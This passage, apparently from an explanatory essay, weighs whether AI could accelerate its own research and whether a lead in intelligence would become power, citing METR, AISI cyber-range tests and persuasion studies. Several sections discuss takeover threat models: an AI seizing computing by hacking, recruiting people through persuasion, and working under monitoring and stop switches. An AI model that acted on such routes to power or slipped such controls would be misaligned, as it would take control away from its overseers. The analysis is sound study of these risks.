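| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 1 year | 12 years |
| First 10 doublings in total | 4.7 years | 10 years | 47 years |
| First 20 doublings in total | 5.2 years | 20 years | about 800 years |

New ideas get harder to find in every column, because c is above zero. Progress can still accelerate despite these diminishing returns, as long as the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Good's prediction fails when c = 1.4, even though AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues likewise stress that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

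With c = 0.7, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 5.4 years. That is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point, perhaps because the software approaches the limit of its efficiency. The practical question is how much more capable AI would become before then.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of software. If progress has been steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every 12 months and effort doubled every 15 months, r would be 1.25.

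In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for several other kinds of software, but the data were too sparse to show whether r exceeds 1 for AI. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With a = 1, that range means each doubling could take from 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the one before. Progress would accelerate at the central estimate but slow rapidly at the low end of the range.

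Past gains may also have come from sources that AI researchers can't easily reproduce. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the improvement in data came from filtering, which AI could take further, but some came from collecting more of the web, which developers can do only once. Patel and Han's largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than leading models use, so the relative gains may be different at full scale.

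### Do experiments need more computing?

The simple model includes only researchers, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by training AI models. With a fixed stock of chips, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results, as biologists wait for cells to grow.

The effect on r can be large. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Suppose r is 1.25 when researchers and computing for experiments grow together. If computing stays fixed and only the number of researchers grows, r falls to 0.55 × 1.25, or about 0.69, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

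This formula still lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of computing, but it is less clear whether it really can. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from data on AI companies. Their main model suggested that labour and computing are strong substitutes, so better researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But when they accounted for experiments near the scale of the best models needing more and more computing, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, research needs labour and computing in fixed proportions, and extra intelligence adds almost nothing without extra chips.

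Whitfill and Wu had little data, especially on wages and research computing, so their results don't show which model is right, but they do show that the answer depends on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are a good guide to how large models will behave, more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, which eases the shortage of computing. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, and full scale keeps growing, the shortage remains.

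Some improvements work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that raises the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of 1.1 and that of runs 100,000 times larger by a factor of 4. A company that compared its methods over many years would credit its researchers with gains that came partly from having more chips. Those gains would shrink if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, when scale has hardly changed, and concludes that this effect weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion only slightly. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

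People may be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can speed up research. AI can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more work, or more capable, so that fewer tasks are left to people. Efficiency gains alone soon run into the limit that Benjamin Jones found for research in general, and only greater capability raises that limit. The paper's model deliberately leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so even if it predicted an intelligence explosion, that result would hold only if chips were not the bottleneck.

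### What the AI companies report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing and organisational investment.

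In an interview the following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the report. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean faster improvement, and the head of an AI company has a commercial interest in describing its progress as self-sustaining. The report is the better evidence, although it may already have been out of date by the interview.

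Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Staff from the evaluation group METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

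When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors, which would fit Google's report.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

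AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump when they arrived. People invented the technique behind reasoning models, and any similar breakthrough would look like an acceleration on a graph. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

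Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

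### Delegated work and faster research

Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its research it delegates to AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing between uses. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

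The amount of work AI does is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. At Google, AI writes most of the code, yet progress has been steady. In July METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implied about its researchers' productivity. If code is of little use without other work, such as planning experiments, researchers would shift their time to that work as coding got faster, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. If extra code is very useful by itself, a much smaller increase in coding speed explains the same output, and we can't tell which is true from the number of lines written.

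Survey evidence is also inconclusive. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them 3 times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people spend the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR gave reasons to suspect that these answers were too high, and its earlier studies of programmers had found much smaller effects.

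In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, had contributed most of the recent growth in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If so, a shortage of chips for training would slow progress less than outsiders had assumed. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as we would expect if experiments were the bottleneck. Finding better algorithms may itself take a great deal of computing.

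### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam is sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that AI already helps to improve itself, but that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that each step forward takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology.

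Naam draws on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate of the gap is much smaller. They calculate that AI research must become at least 15% more productive with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity and 9% to a 2.4-fold increase. Less than a doubling of the gain per point would therefore reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been growing. They call their estimate rough, and the difference between their figure and Naam's shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

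METR found that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace. This finding, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, is the strongest answer to Naam's claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. It surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Suppose better software and larger training runs used to contribute equally to progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate and total progress doubles, software must be improving three times as fast. If software progress depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, tripling it through labour alone requires 9 (3²) times as much labour. If software already contributed nearly all the progress,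 as Kaplan's account suggests, it only has to improve twice as fast, which takes 4 (2²) times as much labour. Cotra's best guess is about 10, because a faster laboratory also uses up its easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so it can't be used as evidence of that. The staff reports are independent evidence, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

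Extra chips may explain much of the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes about 7 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only 3 times as much if computing also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in computing is included, but infers this from the company's incentives rather than its accounts. If this is right, the loop depends on how fast chip production, power supply and investment can grow, as well as on how clever the AI is.

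Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, a year of fast progress doesn't prove that r is above 1. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and new AI tools suddenly triple the pace. If each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, the first takes 4 months, the next about 5, and the fourth about 9. The laboratory would complete four doublings in about two years instead of four years, and for much of that time outsiders might think an explosion had begun. The fifth doubling would take 12 months again. METR measured about one year of progress at Anthropic, and a year is too short to distinguish a burst like this from the start of a lasting acceleration.

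METR's findings are therefore consistent with Naam's claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but his claim that it falls short by a factor of 5 to 10 looks much less secure. That estimate would be hard to reconcile with another year of acceleration, especially if computing power for experiments grew no faster than before.

Developers may also slow the loop on purpose. Kaplan thinks they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to make AI reliably follow human intentions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits to their models' ability and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggests measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that this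 one misses everything a model learns later, including much of its skill at science and programming.

Explosive progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as writing more efficient training code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Self-improvement needs only the narrow capabilities, and AI gets fast feedback on them because a training run produces a score. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving itself on AI research benchmarks, and a laboratory could double its efficiency many times, without the models getting much better at running a factory, treating a patient or helping a biologist.

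## How far would a lead in intelligence become power in the world?

An AI system could outperform people at nearly every intellectual task and still have little influence on events, just as many brilliant people have little power. The question of how much power a lead in intelligence would bring applies both to companies and governments that control the best AI and to an AI system that pursues its own goals.

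### From ability to power

A capability advantage is the amount by which one actor outperforms another at cognitive tasks. It leads to power over others only if four premises hold:

- The advantage produces better ideas, such as plans, inventions or arguments that rivals don't have.
- The actor has the resources to act on those ideas, including money, machines and workers.
- The actor has time to use them before rivals catch up.
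- Other people cooperate, or are unable to resist.

The first atomic bombs show how much three of these can achieve without the fourth. American and allied physicists had the ideas, and the US government spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people to carry them out. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, but in the meantime it took control of much of eastern Europe. The United States had few bombs at first, and neither its public nor its allies wanted another war.

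If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four would be true 41% of the time. A sceptic who gave one premise a 10% chance and the other three 80% would put the total at about 5%. So two people who disagree about only one premise can reach very different conclusions. The chances being multiplied also have to reflect how success at one step helps with the next, since good ideas can earn money and good arguments can win cooperation.

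### Authority, trust and long-term plans

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) mainly doubts the fourth premise. He points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That meaning also links intelligence to power by definition, so we can't learn anything about AI from it. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people with the most of it, such as physicists, don't run the world.

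Patel thinks power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and a cleverer person without the office can't give the same orders. Developers train AI on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at such tasks has much to do with power.

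He is right about individuals, but authority can be delegated. A president's unelected advisers have influence, and an AI system that a president consulted about every decision could have it too. The system would still lose that influence if the president stopped trusting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will forecast much better than trained people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people owe theirs to technology rather than to unusually good brains. They would therefore limit what AI systems are allowed to do rather than how capable they are. For example, a company can monitor an AI agent, give it access only to the files it needs and install a switch that stops it. Their argument contradicts the second premise, because a system without money, machines or access can't carry out its ideas. But the limits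 work only if companies keep them when a rival gains customers by removing its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the cost of accidents to discourage companies from removing them.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists then at Harvard, question the first premise in a 2022 essay on whether AI will take over the world. They accept that AI will far surpass people at short tasks with clear feedback, such as writing code. But they expect extra ability to help much less with plans that take years, because events soon become hard to forecast. People could also use AI tools for the short tasks and keep the long-term planning to themselves. An AI system that schemed for power would then be competing with many people who already do the same.

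Part of their evidence is that chief executives score only about one standard deviation above average on cognitive tests, an IQ of around 115. If planning ability rose steeply with intelligence, they argue, companies would choose much cleverer leaders. This evidence has the same weakness as the Swedish data on top earners, because it shows how able chief executives are, not how well an exceptionally able person would do the job. Boards also choose executives for their contacts, experience and charm. An AI system may not need a twenty-year plan if it can win a long series of short contests, each of which leaves it better placed for the next.

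### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known opposing argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls an advantage decisive if it is enough for the leading project or AI system to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom argues that the first superintelligent system might gain such an advantage, depending mostly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

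His argument on timing concerns the third premise. In past races for important technologies, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two developers have the same chips, but one has software a year ahead of the other's. If software efficiency doubles every nine months, roughly the average since 2019, the leader can run about 2.5 times as many copies of an equally capable AI. That is a useful advantage, but rivals could probably still compete. If efficiency doubled every month, the leader could run 4,096 times as many copies, which could leave rivals unable to compete, provided computing rather than factories or experiments limited both sides.

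Bostrom responds to the second and fourth premises by arguing that some abilities can supply what an AI system lacks. A system that excelled at hacking could steal computing power, and one that excelled at persuasion could recruit people. He also thinks an AI system would hesitate less than the United States did with its atomic bombs, because it would have no voters or rival factions to satisfy. This assumes that the system's many copies would share the same goals and trust one another, which developers have not shown.

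### A society rather than a genius

Patel supports his case by comparing people with countries. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a country's average IQ is closely associated with its prosperity. Patel argues that intelligent people benefit those around them because they save more and cooperate better. Countries with higher average IQs also tend to have better schools and health, so intelligence may explain less of the difference in prosperity than the correlation suggests.

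If Patel's explanation is right, it also supports the opposing view, because developers can copy an AI system. A reader's comment below Patel's essay argues that thousands of nearly identical AI systems working together would resemble a whole community more than a lone physicist. People need both the physicist's knowledge and the politician's ability to direct others, but few people have both. A single AI model could have both, and then each of its copies would too.

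Patel partly agrees. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than one AI to outthink the world. The disagreement is then more about whether AI's power would be spread among many companies and accountable to human owners than about whether AI can become powerful. The swarms of the past year are mixed evidence, because newer models pool their knowledge much better than older ones, but most of Anthropic's swarms of game-building agents still got in one another's way.

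### How small edges decide contests

Small advantages can bring disproportionately large rewards in business as well as in football. Gwern gives the example of a delivery company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. If such a company makes a 3% profit on its sales and better planning saves it 1.5% of sales, its profit rises by half, and it can cut prices until its rivals lose money.

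Repetition makes a small edge more reliable. The table gives the chance of winning a match (that is, most of its games), assuming that the games are independent and there are no draws.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Gwern takes the 94% from the gap between human and computer chess ratings. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at a rating of about 2,882, and the best chess program in 2016, Komodo, was rated 3,358. A stock trader or a hacker may play thousands of small games a year, so even the 55% player in the table would almost certainly win more games than they lost.

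Gwern adds that winnings can compound. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about a third more money after 30 years. The same may be true of countries and companies that reinvest what they gain.

This argument is strong where the same contest repeats under stable rules. But people who keep losing usually copy the winner's methods, form alliances, stop competing or ask a government to intervene. A trader with a 55% chance of winning each trade today may have a 50% chance once everyone has bought the same software. The edge has to last long enough to compound, which again depends on the third premise.

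### How much skill is a queen worth?

Chess gives the clearest measurement of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because a player can start with fewer pieces. The Elo formula predicts the share of points a player will score, counting a draw as half a point. If the player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected share is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 400, this is 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 91%.

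| Rating lead | Expected share of points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The first 400 points of lead add 41 percentage points to a player's score and the next 400 add only 8, since nobody can score more than 100%. But a player who already wins nearly every game can use extra skill to win from a worse starting position.

In 2020 Komodo played six fairly quick games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights. Smerdon won 5–1. His rating was about 2,500, so even with Komodo's 2016 rating, the formula predicts that the program would score about 99% of the points in ordinary games. Without the knight it scored 17%, as expected of a player rated about 280 points below Smerdon. The missing knight therefore lowered Komodo's performance by the equivalent of more than 1,100 rating points. Six games are too few for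 a precise figure, and ratings for programs and people aren't on exactly the same scale.

Later programs did much better with the same handicap. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. An ordinary program chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so in a losing position it rates nearly every move as equally bad. The versions trained for handicap games learned to steer towards complicated positions that people handle badly. Without a knight, Leela has beaten grandmasters in blitz games, in which each side has only a few minutes. Without a queen, it beats many club players at that speed, but a grandmaster with time to think should win nearly every game against it.

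So the number of pieces that skill can make up for varies. Skill makes up for more when the stronger player knows the opponent's weaknesses, or when there is less time, because people make more mistakes when they hurry. An extra queen is also worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner who may soon lose it. If the disadvantage is large enough, skill doesn't help at all. For example, no program can save a lone king from a king and queen if the opponent knows the standard method.

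Chess overstates the value of intelligence in some ways. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A government facing a hostile AI system could change the rules, find allies or cut off the electricity. In the real world, the more intelligent side also has to learn how its opponents behave from scarce and misleading data.

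In other ways chess understates how much power a lead in intelligence could bring. A chess player can't earn more pieces, recruit the opponent's bishop or invent a new weapon. Players always know they are in a game and who the opponent is, but the victim of a fraud or a break-in may not notice it until it is over. Chess players also take turns. Even a modest player could beat a grandmaster by making two moves for each of the grandmaster's, and an AI system that thinks many times faster than people would have a similar advantage wherever it could also act quickly.

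### Breaking into a simulated company

AI ability has turned into practical effect most quickly in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that they must break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

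AI models solved a much harder cyber range in less than a day. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
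|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. Both Astra models also did original research, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The older Sol model came out in July, so models went from constant failure to constant success in a few months. An attack is a long chain of steps, so the models may have become reliable enough to complete one, as may also have happened with long proofs.

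The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and that no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

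The test strongly supports the first premise and, at $168 a run, the second. It provides much less evidence about the fourth, because nobody was there to resist. An intruder who gets into a real company still has to avoid detection and use the access before the staff shut it off.

Tests on real products show smaller gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests in which the model had to find previously unknown flaws in software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

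Hacking still suits AI unusually well. An attack consists of information, so it needs no factory, and the agent usually finds out within seconds whether a step worked. The victim's computers also provide the resources for the next step. Few other routes to power have all these advantages.

### A deep result that broke no codes

Cryptography is also made of information, but a major discovery there had almost no immediate effect. If anyone built a large quantum computer, it could break many of the codes that now protect the internet. The leading replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find the grid point closest to a given position.

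In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some of these problems. The computation it needs grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had thought. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking the current US standards. It needs vastly more computation against them than older attacks do, and even those need far more than anyone has.

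A method can be much better in theory but much worse in practice, because slower growth in the number of steps helps only when problems are large enough. The table compares two imaginary attacks on a lattice of size n. The old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps, and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²) steps, which starts higher but grows more slowly.

| Size n | Steps, old attack | Steps, new attack |
|---|---|---|
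| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,136 |

The new attack is hopeless at n = 256 and far better at n = 16,384, though still impossible to run. The US standards keep their basic lattices at size 256 and gain security by combining more of them, so they stay at the small sizes where the attack is weakest. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions.

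The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It recommends combining two codes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break both. Anthropic's results helped defenders as well as attackers, because they also strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits.

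A second discovery may matter more, but its details are secret. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently found flaws in the mathematics of some codes now in use. On 2 December, US security agencies said these findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected codes, so outsiders can't tell whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer codes by the middle of 2027.

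They told the government about the discovery, which gave defenders time to prepare, and that choice mattered as much as how deep the discovery was. A developer that found a practical way to break such codes and kept it secret could have read other people's messages until somebody noticed. The third premise therefore depends partly on whether the leader reveals its lead.

### Larger models and political persuasion

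Persuasion would directly satisfy the fourth premise, because persuaded people cooperate willingly. If the ability to persuade rose steeply with intelligence, an AI system would need few resources of its own.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. The researchers had 24 language models of very different sizes write messages on ten American political issues, then showed the messages to nearly 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly, and the best models did little better than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject. The best models already did both almost perfectly, so they had little room to improve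 on either.

A second study used conversations instead of written messages, so that the models could answer objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model increased the shift in people's opinions by about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points.

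How developers trained and instructed a model made more difference. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. Instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, mainly by getting them to use more facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims, so some of their effect may fade once people check those claims.

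These results count against the idea that a slightly smarter model could talk anyone into anything. But the models tested are now well out of date, and the studies measured only the effect of one message or one short conversation about politics on people who had agreed to take part. They don't show what a much more capable system could do over months as a trusted adviser. Such a system also might not need to persuade the average person, and the studies don't show how well it could find the few people whose help it needed.

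Small effects can also decide a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Wisconsin by less than one percentage point, so a shift of 1.6 points in votes could have changed the result. But a shift in survey opinions may not produce an equal shift in votes, and a campaign would first have to get millions of people to talk to its AI. If both campaigns managed that, much of the effect would cancel out.

### Relative and absolute advantage

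An absolute gain is an improvement in what one side can do, while a relative advantage is the gap between that side and its rivals. Curing a disease takes absolute ability, because no rival is improving in response. Winning an election or a war depends mainly on relative advantage. If two equally rated chess players both gain 400 rating points, they play much better, but each beats the other as often as before. If only one of them gains 100 points, that player's expected share of the points in their games rises from 50% to 64%.

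So a modest improvement can decide a rivalry if only one side has it, and how long a lead lasts is crucial because even a huge improvement may decide nothing once both sides have it. AISI found that in hacking, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap. It warned that this didn't show how soon they would match the large jumps of spring 2026. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that once attackers and defenders have similar tools, the advantage will come from whatever AI can't yet do, such as planting an insider in the target organisation.

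Equal gains can still change a contest. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender searches first and fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker then searches and needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
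|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

The two sides are equally skilled in every row, but as their skill increases, the attacker's chances rise and then fall. At low skill, neither side finds much. At moderate skill, the defender fixes many flaws but always leaves some for the attacker. At high skill, almost nothing remains to find. Two copies of the same model would also tend to notice the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. Real defenders are slower than the one modeled here because many companies take months to install a fix. Every new version of a program can also bring new flaws.

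Shared gains can also shift power from people to AI without shifting it between rival companies. If every company hands its planning to equally good AI, none gains on the others, but a company that kept the work for people would fall behind. Each would have a reason to delegate more, even if its owners would prefer that nobody did. Patel's automated companies could come to run much of the economy in this way without any one of them winning a decisive advantage. Their owners would keep control only as long as they could understand and overrule the AI.
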